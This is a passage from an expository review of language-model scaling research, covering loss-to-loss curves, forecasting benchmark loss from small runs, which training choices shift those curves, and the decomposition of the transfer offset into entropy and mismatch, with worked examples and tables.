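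Suppose the size and data terms of a pretraining loss are both 0.25, and a benchmark curve has K = 1 and κ = 0.5. The reducible benchmark loss is √0.50 = 0.71. An infinitely large model alone would lower it by 0.21, to √0.25 = 0.50, and so would unlimited data alone. Both together would lower it by the full 0.71. A Chinchilla law that matched the two separate reductions would add them and predict a joint reduction of only 0.41.

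The Harvard results are in tension with the ladder's first step, which fits the Chinchilla formula to task loss. If pretraining loss follows that formula, task loss cannot follow it exactly on any benchmark where κ differs from 1. The ladder's errors fit this explanation, since its first step was accurate on HellaSwag, where κ is 1.08, and far off on ARC-Easy, where κ is 0.36. A law in total compute alone, E + A/C^α, keeps its form for any κ, and replacing N and D with compute greatly reduced the ladder's errors on the ARC tests. The match may be a coincidence, because the κ values come from different models and training text, and a Chinchilla formula with freely fitted exponents can imitate some of the curvature that κ introduces.

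Brandfonbrener's team says at one point that its own formula is the only one compatible with the curve, and elsewhere that it does not rule out others. The weaker statement is right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is exactly what a translated Chinchilla law looks like. Another translation turns k into κk and leaves α and β alone, so this form survives too.

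Their evidence also suggests that ordinary pretraining loss is not additive. They estimated the mixed derivative directly from the losses in two sets of training runs, which covered 404 and 134 combinations of size and data. In the first set, it was non-zero everywhere and mostly negative. A negative value means that extra data helps a larger model more. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. For runs well beyond the range of the fit, the average error in predicted loss fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7% with theirs on one set, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. On a set of code models and on the original Chinchilla measurements, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two formulas did about equally well.

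Liu and Gore (2026) defend the additive form in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that general features of current models fix the exponents and that the training data changes only the coefficients. If so, κ would be 1 between any two training sets, and the range from 0.88 to 1.13 would reflect errors in the fits or models too small to follow the final trend. However, their argument does not support the common best size, because they expect data to affect the size and data coefficients separately, whereas a loss-to-loss curve with κ = 1 multiplies both by the same K.

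A simple theoretical model partly supports each side. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed a linear model whose data had a power-law structure. The ratio of its losses on two datasets stayed constant as training data grew, which corresponds to κ = 1, but its scaling law contained a term that combined N and D. The model does not cover tests on text unlike the training data.

### Eight runs in place of 88

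The team then tested a practical case in which a developer has 88 models trained on one dataset and can train only eight on a new one. They fitted a train-to-train curve to the eight new models and their counterparts on the old dataset, then used it to translate the old scaling law to the new dataset. Eight models are too few to estimate the new dataset's irreducible loss, E₁, separately, so the team fitted E₁ as a third constant in the curve.

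The table gives each law's R², the share of the variation in all 88 models' losses on the new dataset that the law explains. The middle column is an average over the five possible old datasets.

| New dataset | Separate law fitted to 8 | Law translated with 8 | Law fitted to all 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 0.450 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| ProofPile 2 | 0.928 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 0.947 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
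| FineWeb-Edu | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| FineWeb | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| SlimPajama | 0.975 | 0.991 | 0.992 |

Translation was almost as accurate as training all 88 models. The separate law did worse because its five constants had to be fitted to eight points, and it failed on StarCoder. This comparison covers only small models, whose losses vary so widely that a high R² is fairly easy to reach. It shows that a developer can skip most of the small runs, but it gives little evidence of how accurate a forecast would be for a much larger model.

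### Forecasting a larger model's benchmark loss

For that, the team used the 3.3-billion-parameter models. In this experiment the developer has already trained one of them on FineWeb-Edu and wants to know what benchmark loss the same run would reach on a different dataset, again with only eight small models on the new data. The team compared five methods:

- a general train-to-test curve, from the FineWeb-Edu model's pretraining loss to the new model's benchmark loss
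- a test-to-test curve, from the FineWeb-Edu model's benchmark loss to the new model's
- a curve from compute to benchmark loss, fitted to the eight new models alone
- a full scaling law in N and D, fitted to the same eight
- no adjustment, which assumes that the new model will have the same benchmark loss as the old one

The errors are relative to the measured loss and averaged over the five new datasets.

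| Method | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU, humanities | MMLU, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-test | 1.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Test-to-test | 1.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 6.4% |
| Compute only | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Scaling law | 2.1% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| No adjustment | 9.2% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

The train-to-test curve beat the compute-only curve on three of the four benchmarks, by a clear margin on ARC-Easy and the humanities. Each figure is based on five large models, so a difference as small as 1.6% versus 1.7% isn't meaningful.

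The test-to-test curve had the smallest error on HellaSwag but missed the humanities loss by 23.1%, twice the error of making no adjustment. The team attributes such failures to noise. When both losses come from a noisy benchmark, errors in the known loss distort the fitted curve, and error in the large model's own measurement then adds to the forecast error. Pretraining loss is much less noisy, so the train-to-test curve is safer for a developer who cannot check the result.

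At the slope of the ladder's MMLU curve, a 2.8% error in loss would shift predicted accuracy by nearly two percentage points. ARC-Easy loss was hard to predict here, as it was for the ladder.

### Which loss tracks accuracy

The main experiments predict only loss, but in an appendix Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried to predict the share of wrong answers from pretraining loss, using a shifted power law with a free offset. It worked fairly well for the average of seven tests, much as Gadre's group had found, but was systematically wrong for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. The error predicted by a power law keeps rising with loss, even when the model is only guessing and its actual error stays at chance level. Adding a ceiling at chance level helped on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have biased the curves for OpenBookQA and SciQ, a science test.

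A second drawback of pretraining loss was that each training dataset gave a different curve. When the team plotted the share of wrong answers against benchmark loss instead, models from all six datasets fell roughly on a single curve for each test. Two models with the same loss on the correct answers made about the same number of mistakes, even if one was trained on web pages and the other on code. The pattern was less clear at high loss on HellaSwag and SciQ, and the team found no formula it trusted for the curve's shape.

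This supports using task loss as the intermediate quantity in two-step prediction, and in particular Meta's assumption that one sigmoid can relate task loss to accuracy for models trained on different data.

### The weak point: irreducible loss

All these experiments used the same architecture and training settings, and all the benchmarks were multiple-choice. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) later found that shifted power laws generally fit other architectures and settings too, though less well at high loss.

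Brandfonbrener's team thinks the irreducible losses are the most likely cause of its bad fits, and expects them to cause problems when extrapolating beyond 20 times the compute. Estimates of the irreducible loss depend on the formula used. For FineWeb-Edu, the team's own formula gave 1.97 and the Chinchilla formula gave 2.00. In one of Videau's sets of runs, changing the formula moved the estimate from 0.45 to 0.03, because a lower k can account for the same flattening of the loss as a higher E.

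An error in E₀ matters more as models improve. By the fitted law, the reducible loss on FineWeb-Edu is about 0.48 for the best small model and 0.25 for the 3.3-billion-parameter one, so an error of 0.03 would be 6% of the reducible loss for the first and 12% for the second. With K and κ held fixed, the same error would change the larger model's predicted ARC-Easy loss by about 0.12 nats, or 4%. If a model's pretraining loss fell below the estimated E₀, the bracket would be negative and the curve would give no prediction.

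## Which training choices move the loss-to-loss curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one set of training settings, so their experiments didn't show whether a developer can keep using an old curve after changing something other than the data. *LLMs on the Line* tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, while nearly every other change moved it very little.

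### Along the curve or off it

The team trained a base set of models and fitted a curve to their losses. It then changed one factor, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether they fell on the original curve. Earlier research on image classifiers had used the same approach and found that most design choices did not change the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images.

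A training change can improve a model without moving the curve. On the Harvard team's curve for FineWeb-Edu, a pretraining loss of 2.80 corresponds to a HellaSwag loss of 2.88, and a pretraining loss of 2.70 corresponds to 2.78. Suppose a new optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) lowers a model's pretraining loss from 2.80 to 2.70. If the measured HellaSwag loss is 2.78, the model has moved along the curve, and the developer can keep using that curve. If it is 2.65, models trained with the new optimiser lie on a different curve, which the developer also has to fit.

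The team trained models with 59 to 420 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or The Pile. It had removed copyrighted material from The Pile, a large and varied text collection. Training stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest runs used only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The team also included larger published models, with up to 20 billion parameters. Most curves are based on 200 to 800 checkpoints from runs with different model sizes and random seeds.

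Both losses in each pair come from the same model. The horizontal axis shows the loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, even for models trained on other data, and the vertical axis shows the average loss on other held-out texts or on ten benchmarks. Using C4 loss on the horizontal axis instead led to the same conclusions.

Shifted power laws fit the losses well even on benchmarks where accuracy never beat chance, as with a Mamba model on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA.

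### How far each change moved the curve

The last column gives the area between the base curve and the curve after the change, for losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

| Factor | What the team compared | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba, GPT | 0.02 |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
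| Optimiser settings | Two learning rates, two schedules, two weight decays | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens | 0.01 |

The average gap between the curves, which is the area divided by the width of the interval, is 0.11 bits per byte for training data and at most 0.01 for everything else. On the ladder's MMLU curve, a gap of 0.11 would change accuracy by about nine points, and a gap of 0.01 by less than one. The small gaps may be mostly noise in the fits. The area between the base curve and each of the curves for model size, context length and optimiser settings is 0.02, but the area between any two of those three curves is at most 0.01.

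Some changes to the training data barely move the curve. For example, published models trained on The Pile lay on almost the same curve as models trained on a deduplicated version of it. Deduplication makes a dataset smaller but leaves its mix of subjects and styles largely unchanged.

The result for optimisers is narrower than it sounds. The team also tried Adam, an older relative of the AdamW optimiser, but most of those models failed to converge and it left them out. Every model in the comparison therefore used AdamW. The team tried learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.003, and weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1. (Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step.)

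### Why the tokenizer dropped off the list

The first version of the paper listed two main factors, the training data and the tokenizer. In that version, even changing how the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text were handled visibly shifted the curve. The later version measures loss in bits per byte and lists only the training data as a main factor.

Measuring loss per token can create such a shift. In a hypothetical example, two models both have a loss of 0.95 bits per byte on web text and 1.20 on benchmark answers. Their tokens average the same length on the answers but different lengths on web text.

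| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token, web text | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Bytes per token, answers | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss per token, web text (nats) | 2.96 | 2.63 |
| Loss per token, answers (nats) | 3.33 | 3.33 |

When loss is plotted per token, the two models differ by 0.33 nats, so the second appears to have a much lower pretraining loss but no better benchmark result. They fall on the same point when loss is plotted in bits per byte. A developer who changes tokenizers can therefore keep using an old curve if it is in bits per byte.

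### Llama against Mamba

The small effect of architecture is more surprising, because Llama and Mamba process text in very different ways. Llama is a transformer, which has direct access to every earlier token in its context when it predicts the next one. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it with each new one.

The next table compares two pairs of models. The models in each pair have the same training data and tokenizer and are nearly the same size. Losses are in nats per token.

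| Training data | Loss measured on | Mamba, 421 million | Llama, 417 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Benchmarks, average | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Held-out FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Benchmarks, average | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | ARC-Easy | 5.27 | 5.73 |

The Llama and Mamba models trained on The Pile are almost identical on the benchmarks. Those trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same pretraining loss as each other, but Mamba's average benchmark loss is 0.16 lower than Llama's. On ARC-Easy the gap is 0.46, which means Mamba typically gives each token of a correct answer about 1.6 times the probability that Llama does.

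If tokens average four bytes, 0.16 nats per token is about 0.06 bits per byte, several times the average gap between the fitted curves. The finding that architecture hardly matters applies to curves fitted to hundreds of checkpoints, and two individual models can differ by more. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the architecture caused the difference or whether a second run would have removed it. Among these models, the choice of data still matters much more, since both models trained on FineWeb-Edu have a benchmark loss at least 0.6 lower than their counterparts trained on The Pile.

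One architectural detail, tied embeddings, did cause models to deviate from the curve of others trained on the same data, and the team could not explain why. A language model needs an embedding table at the input and a table at the output that turns vectors into token probabilities. Models with tied embeddings use the same table for both.

This could matter for a model ladder, because a developer might reasonably tie the embeddings in the small models, where tying saves the largest share of parameters, but not in the target. With 128,000 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, each table has 131 million parameters, so two separate tables make up over 60% of the 417-million-parameter Llama. Until someone explains the deviation, making the same choice at every size is safer.

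### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If only the training data moves the curve, two models with the same data and the same pretraining loss should also have the same loss on every benchmark. Lourie and colleagues go further and assume that such models have the same capabilities, an assumption they call perplexity-capability correspondence. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so equal loss means equal perplexity.

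A developer who keeps the data fixed and assumes that pretraining loss determines capabilities can compare two designs by loss alone, without forecasting benchmark scores. The design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding capabilities with less compute. The assumption fails when the data changes, so Lourie's team recommends its method only for research on the model itself.

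Lourie and colleagues credit the correspondence to *LLMs on the Line*, but that paper measured ability by the loss on correct answers, so its results don't show whether models with equal pretraining loss also have equal accuracy. Lourie's team checked this in models with 4 to 134 million parameters, comparing two placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a network within a steady range. On ARC-Easy and several other tests, accuracy had the same relationship to pretraining loss under both placements. Models this small have a limited range of scores, so the check could easily have missed differences that appear in larger models.

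### Evidence on loss

Support for equal benchmark loss comes from a finer comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on FineWeb, using six optimisers that included Adam and Muon, a newer method that updates whole matrices of parameters together. Then they asked whether two models' losses differ by the same amount on every token d of held-out text:

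L₁(d) − L₂(d) = C.

If changing the optimiser shifts a model's losses only by a constant, a better optimiser lowers the loss equally on every kind of text. Researchers measured agreement with this rule on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the 124-million-parameter models, every optimiser scored above 0.95 against Adam after 2,000 training steps. Moderate architecture changes also preserved the pattern, but training on data from a different source could break it.

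The rule can't be exact for single tokens, because a loss of 0.01 cannot fall by 0.05. Zhang and colleagues compared averages over batches of text, where such cases don't show up. The rule is also unlikely to hold on every benchmark, since ARC-Easy loss fell faster than HellaSwag loss in the Harvard experiments. The result therefore supports a common curve mainly for text similar to the training data.

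A direct counterexample comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, who designed an optimiser to get better benchmark results from the same pretraining loss. Training text comes from several sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each would be best served by slightly different parameters. Two models can have the same average loss even though these separate optima lie close together for one model and far apart for the other. In a simplified case where every source has a quadratic loss with curvature a, the expected loss on a new source is

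L_new = L_train + aσ²/K,

where K is the number of training sources and σ² is the spread of their optima. For the same training loss, a smaller spread gives a lower loss on unfamiliar text. To reduce the spread, Nexus takes a small step for one randomly chosen source after another, then passes the total movement to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. This favours updates that help several sources at once.

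In a model with 3 billion parameters, Nexus left the pretraining loss almost unchanged but lowered the loss on text unlike the training data by 0.012. This refutes the claim that equal pretraining loss on the same data gives equal loss elsewhere, but it hardly affects forecasts of task loss, because the difference is smaller than the typical forecast error. The Harvard team's train-to-test curve predicted HellaSwag loss with an average error of 1.6%, or nearly 0.04 nats at a loss of 2.3. The Nexus paper also reports a 15% improvement in accuracy on GSM8K, so a difference in loss too small to matter when forecasting task loss may accompany a large difference in ability.

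### Evidence on accuracy

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared training loss directly with the accuracy of models that had not been fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task). Most current models use pre-norm, which normalises the input to each layer. Chen and Wei's design, KEEL, also normalises after each layer and gives more weight to the shortcut that carries information past the layer.

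One experiment compared a pre-norm model with a KEEL model trained at the same learning rate. Another compared two pre-norm models, one wide with few layers and the other narrow and very deep. All four models had about 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The table groups their accuracies on 14 tests. The four knowledge tests are MMLU, CommonsenseQA and two Chinese exam collections, CMMLU and C-Eval.

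| | Pre-norm | KEEL | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Clearly lower | Clearly higher |
| All 14 tests | 49.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| Four knowledge tests | 50.4% | 54.0% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Other ten tests | 49.1% | 48.9% | 50.9% | 50.1% |

(The paper prints an average of 50.5% for KEEL, but its 14 scores average 50.3%.)

In both experiments, the model with the lower loss did clearly worse on the four knowledge tests and slightly better on the other ten. Sorting the tests after seeing the scores exaggerates the contrast, and there was only one run of each model. Still, a gap of 2.3 points on a test as long as MMLU is too large to come from the choice of questions alone.

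The test format may explain part of it. If Chen and Wei used multiple-choice knowledge tests, KEEL and the deep model may simply have learned sooner to answer with the option letters, which Gu and colleagues' model learned only late in training.

These results contradict perplexity-capability correspondence, because among models trained on the same data, those with lower loss did no better on average. The results are compatible with the loss-to-loss curve, since Chen and Wei did not measure the loss on correct answers. They are also compatible with the check by Lourie's team, which named ARC-Easy as a suitable test. In both of Chen and Wei's comparisons, the model with the lower loss scored higher on ARC-Easy, by 1.3 and 1.2 points.

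*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) provides a weaker case. Two 130-million-parameter Mamba models trained with different optimisers had validation losses 0.017 apart, but their average accuracies on seven tests were 41.7% and 42.0%. At four bytes per token, the loss gap is about 0.006 bits per byte, which would amount to only half a point of accuracy on the ladder's MMLU curve. Most differences between the two models were within the noise, so the experiment could neither confirm nor refute the correspondence.

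### After fine-tuning

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different weight decays, then fine-tuned them and tested them on the fine-tuning tasks. The table shows which of the tested weight decays gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
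|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The over-trained OLMo-2 model shows the sharpest contrast. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the two higher weight decays gave better results after fine-tuning. The difference of almost 0.1 between the lowest and highest loss is large. By the refitted Chinchilla law, cutting a billion-parameter model's training data from 140 billion tokens to less than a third of that would raise its loss by about the same amount.

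*LLMs on the Line* could not have found this effect because it tested no weight decay above 0.1, and Han and colleagues found that values below 0.1 barely affect pretraining loss. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger decay makes a model easier to adapt. In their models, it reduced overfitting to the training text and let simple classifiers identify a passage's sentiment or topic more accurately from the model's internal vectors.

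These results don't contradict the claim about equal loss, which concerns models before fine-tuning. Pretraining loss does not measure how well a model will learn from the new data used in fine-tuning. A developer who chose the weight decay by pretraining loss would have picked 0.1 for the over-trained model, which was the worst of those three values after fine-tuning.

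## Why the curve shifts: the task's own entropy and the mismatch with training text

Changing the training data moves the loss-to-loss curve far more than changing the architecture or the optimiser does. Information theory partly explains why. The curve ends at the transfer offset, E(1|0), which is the loss that an ideal model of text 0, the training text, would still have on text 1. This offset is the sum of text 1's own unpredictability and the extra loss from having learned the probabilities of a different text.

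### Entropy plus mismatch

An ideal model of text 0 has unlimited parameters and data, so its predictions match the true probabilities in text 0. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an outcome x in text 0 and p₁(x) its probability in text 1. On text 1, the outcome x occurs with frequency p₁(x) and costs the model −ln p₀(x), so the average loss is

E(1|0) = −Σ p₁(x) ln p₀(x).

Adding and subtracting Σ p₁(x) ln p₁(x) gives

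E(1|0) = −Σ p₁(x) ln p₁(x) + Σ p₁(x) ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)).

The first sum is the entropy of text 1, which is also the loss of an ideal model of text 1. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two texts. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they have the same probabilities.

Suppose only two words, A and B, can come next.

| Word | Probability in text 1 | Probability in text 0 | Entropy (nats) | Mismatch (nats) |
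|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.095 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.230 | −0.139 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The ideal model of text 0 has a loss of 0.551 on text 1, which is the entropy of text 1 (0.325) plus the mismatch (0.226). In the other direction, a model trained on text 1 and tested on text 0 would have a mismatch of 0.311, because it would be overconfident about A.

The identity is standard, and several papers apply it to language models. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a fitted irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss approximates the divergence between data and model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same split for an answer given a question. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) can calculate both parts because it generates its own text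 from known probabilities.

All three compare a text with a model's predictions. The formula for E(1|0) follows when the model is an ideal model of some other text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues and *LLMs on the Line* define the offset as a minimum loss and do not separate it into entropy and mismatch. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also call it an entropy term, which is accurate for a model tested on its own training text but leaves out the mismatch when the model is tested on other text.

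### What more data can remove

A small model that has barely begun to learn text 0 might give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss of 0.693 on text 1 has three parts.

| Part of the loss | Nats | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete learning of text 0 | 0.142 | A larger model or more of text 0 |
| Mismatch | 0.226 | Training text that is more like text 1 |
| Entropy of text 1 | 0.325 | Nothing, unless the task changes |

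The ideal model of text 0 may not be the best model of text 1. A model that assigned A a probability of 0.7 would be wrong about text 0, but its loss on text 1 would be only 0.441. The offset is therefore a limit, and it is the minimum loss on text 1 only if the losses on the two texts fall together all the way.

A developer can reduce the mismatch by adding text 1 to the training data, and in theory a small amount is enough. If a share w of the training documents comes from text 1, an ideal model gives each text 1 document at least w times the probability that an ideal model of text 1 alone would give it, so the extra loss is at most −ln w for the whole document. With a share of 1%, that is 4.6 nats, or less than 0.01 nats per token in a 500-token document. The bound is less useful for benchmark answers, because a large part of the 4.6 nats could fall on an answer of a few tokens.

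Real models are far from this limit, and for them the share matters a great deal.

### Mismatch in measured losses

Nobody knows the true entropy of ordinary text, but it cancels when we subtract the losses of two models tested on the same text. The result is the difference between the models' divergences from that text. *LLMs on the Line* gives the losses needed for this comparison. The table lists them, in nats per token, for three Mamba models with 421 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens.

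| Training text | Loss on C4 | Loss on The Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 |

On The Pile, the model trained on C4 has a loss 1.38 nats higher than the model trained on The Pile. On C4, the model trained on The Pile is only 0.53 nats worse than the model trained on C4. This difference makes sense because The Pile is a varied collection, while C4 contains only web pages. The gaps are 1.30 and 0.54 for Llama models of nearly the same size, so they hardly depend on the architecture. Mismatch accounts for only part of these gaps, however, because models this small have not finished learning their own training text.

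Mismatch also explains why the Harvard team's English-to-code curves flatten out well above 0.85, the irreducible loss of models trained on StarCoder itself.

For HellaSwag, Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated a separate offset for each training text. It was between 2.08 and 2.12 nats for the four collections made up mostly of web pages or educational text, 2.39 for ProofPile 2 and 2.48 for StarCoder. HellaSwag's entropy is the same in every case, so the differences come from mismatch. Training on StarCoder instead of FineWeb increases the mismatch by 0.40 nats. FineWeb's offset of 2.08 is HellaSwag's entropy plus FineWeb's mismatch, and there is no way to tell from these figures how much each contributes.

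### What the identity leaves open

The identity determines only the end point of the curve, so K and κ, which describe how real models approach it, have to be measured separately. On the HellaSwag curves, for example, a StarCoder model can be 0.91 nats above its FineWeb counterpart, but only 0.40 of that gap would remain in the limit. Two datasets with the same offset could still differ a lot at every model size a developer can afford to train. The identity also implies that the end point does not depend on architecture or optimiser, but it does not explain why models far from the end point also share a curve.

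Some contexts never occur in the training text. For these contexts, text 0 has no probabilities for what comes next, so the ideal model's prediction is undefined. A real network still makes a prediction, which depends on how it generalises.

Benchmarks raise a further problem because they measure the loss on only one wording of the answer, given the question. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb, and a model gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.6 and "CO₂" 0.4. The model knows the answer, but its loss on "carbon dioxide" is 0.51 nats. Some of this loss is entropy if the people who write such questions vary their wording as much as web text does, but all of it is mismatch if they always write "carbon dioxide". A developer cannot tell which is the case from one recorded answer per question.

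The entropy also depends on the prompt. Solved examples can show the model which wording to expect, and a list of options rules out most other wordings. Changing the prompt can therefore lower the minimum achievable loss, which scaling cannot do.

Finally, the end point is an extrapolation. No model can have an average loss below the entropy of the text, so the entropy is at most the lowest measured loss. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the best model, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638 bits per byte, while the extrapolated irreducible loss was 0.593. The researchers repeated their calculations with values between the two. *LLMs on the Line* used the lowest measured loss as the end point for a few published models, because they varied too little in size or data to fit a scaling law. That value is too high if the loss would have kept falling.

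The Harvard offset of 0.07 for ARC-Easy is probably too low, because it would leave almost no room for mismatch or for different wordings of an answer.

### Barnett's transfer gap

Fine-tuning provides another way to estimate mismatch, because it shows how much a model still gains from the target text itself. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula from earlier work on images:

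L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E,

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the transfer gap. With unlimited pretraining, the first term in the brackets vanishes and G remains, so only fine-tuning can reduce the loss further. E is the loss that remains after unlimited fine-tuning.

Barnett took 15 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B, a model trained on The Pile, and fine-tuned each on five target texts, using ten amounts of each text, from 10 to 1,100 tokens. The 750 runs were so short that together they took only about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. The table gives the fitted values in nats per token, with 95% intervals.

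| Target text | Transfer gap, G | Irreducible loss, E | G + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.57 (2.34–3.05) | 0.54 (0.05–0.81) | 3.1 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 (0.95–1.98) | 1.37 (0.83–1.59) | 2.7 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 (0.44–0.86) | 1.37 (1.18–1.46) | 2.0 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 (0.52–0.60) | 2.68 (2.58–2.72) | 3.2 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 (0.00–0.17) | 1.76 (1.72–1.89) | 1.9 |

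G varied more across the five texts than any other constant, while the pretraining exponent α stayed between 0.61 and 0.76. For the invented biographies, the formula implies that with 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning text, unlimited further pretraining would lower the loss by only 0.02, but doubling the fine-tuning text would lower it by 0.09. A developer facing a large gap would therefore do better to spend money on collecting target text.

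Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome because DNA is so unlike English, but he found a smaller gap than for the emails. He attributes this to the genome's high entropy and to its having little structure that a model can learn. A string of random digits would be an extreme case, because a model has no mismatch left once it learns that the digits are random. If he is right, a text can look very unlike English and still have a small mismatch.

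Another possible explanation is that Barnett's runs were too short. They stop at 1,100 tokens, so any structure that takes longer to learn would count as irreducible loss, and a genome could easily contain such structure. The losses on the genome were also erratic, which Barnett attributes to how much it differs from the training text.

G + E roughly corresponds to mismatch plus entropy, since the formula approaches G + E after unlimited pretraining without fine-tuning. But the model's size is fixed, so some of G + E reflects what a 2.8-billion-parameter model cannot learn. The Enron emails had a gap of 0.60, even though The Pile already contained them and an ideal model of The Pile should have had almost no mismatch with them.

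The division between G and E is also weakly determined. Barnett tested several formulas on the invented biographies by predicting runs with more data than those used in the fit. The versions with and without E had practically the same root-mean-square error (0.126).

### Choosing text that resembles the benchmarks

If mismatch raises benchmark loss, training on text closer to the benchmarks should lower it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

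1. An embedding model turns benchmark questions with their answers, and a sample of 10 million web documents, into vectors that are close together when the texts are similar.
2. Each benchmark example ranks the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. A fast classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of the sample, then scores the whole collection. The team trains on the highest-scoring documents, normally keeping 10% of all tokens.

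The team used only the benchmarks' training questions to select documents, and tested models on separate questions. Selecting with the test questions instead gave almost the same average accuracy (62.4% against 62.3%).

Scoring documents by their best single match gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% when documents had to be similar to many examples at once. This fits the mismatch formula, which penalises training text most for lacking something the target contains. Having a few documents for every question is better than having many near the average question.

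The team compared the datasets by compute multiplier. A multiplier of 4.7 means that compute-optimal models need 1/4.7 of the compute to reach the same accuracy. The next table covers DCLM-RefinedWeb, one of the two web collections. The accuracies come from 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline is an existing filter that favours text resembling explanations and instructions.

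| Selection method | Ten main tests | 39 other tests | Compute multiplier, main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 44.2% | 1.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% | 2.6 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 other tests | 65.0% | 46.4% | 3.1 |
| BETR aimed at the ten main tests | 66.5% | 44.2% | 4.7 |

Targeting the ten main tests raised their average by 3.2 points but did not improve the other 39. On the second collection, Nemotron-CC, the multiplier was again 4.7, and the other tests gained 3.5 points, though DCLM-Baseline gained more. When the team repeated a smaller run ten times, the main average had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so the main result is probably not due to luck.

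The gains varied widely between tests. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande. The team suspects that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

Training text that is closer to one benchmark can be further from another. Selecting text to match MMLU alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 27.4% to 53.0% but lowered its HellaSwag score from 56.1% to 50.8%. Part of the MMLU gain may come from learning the lettered answer format sooner, since the model trained without selection still scored close to chance. For its scaling laws, the team switched MMLU to ranked classification.

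### How certain the end points are

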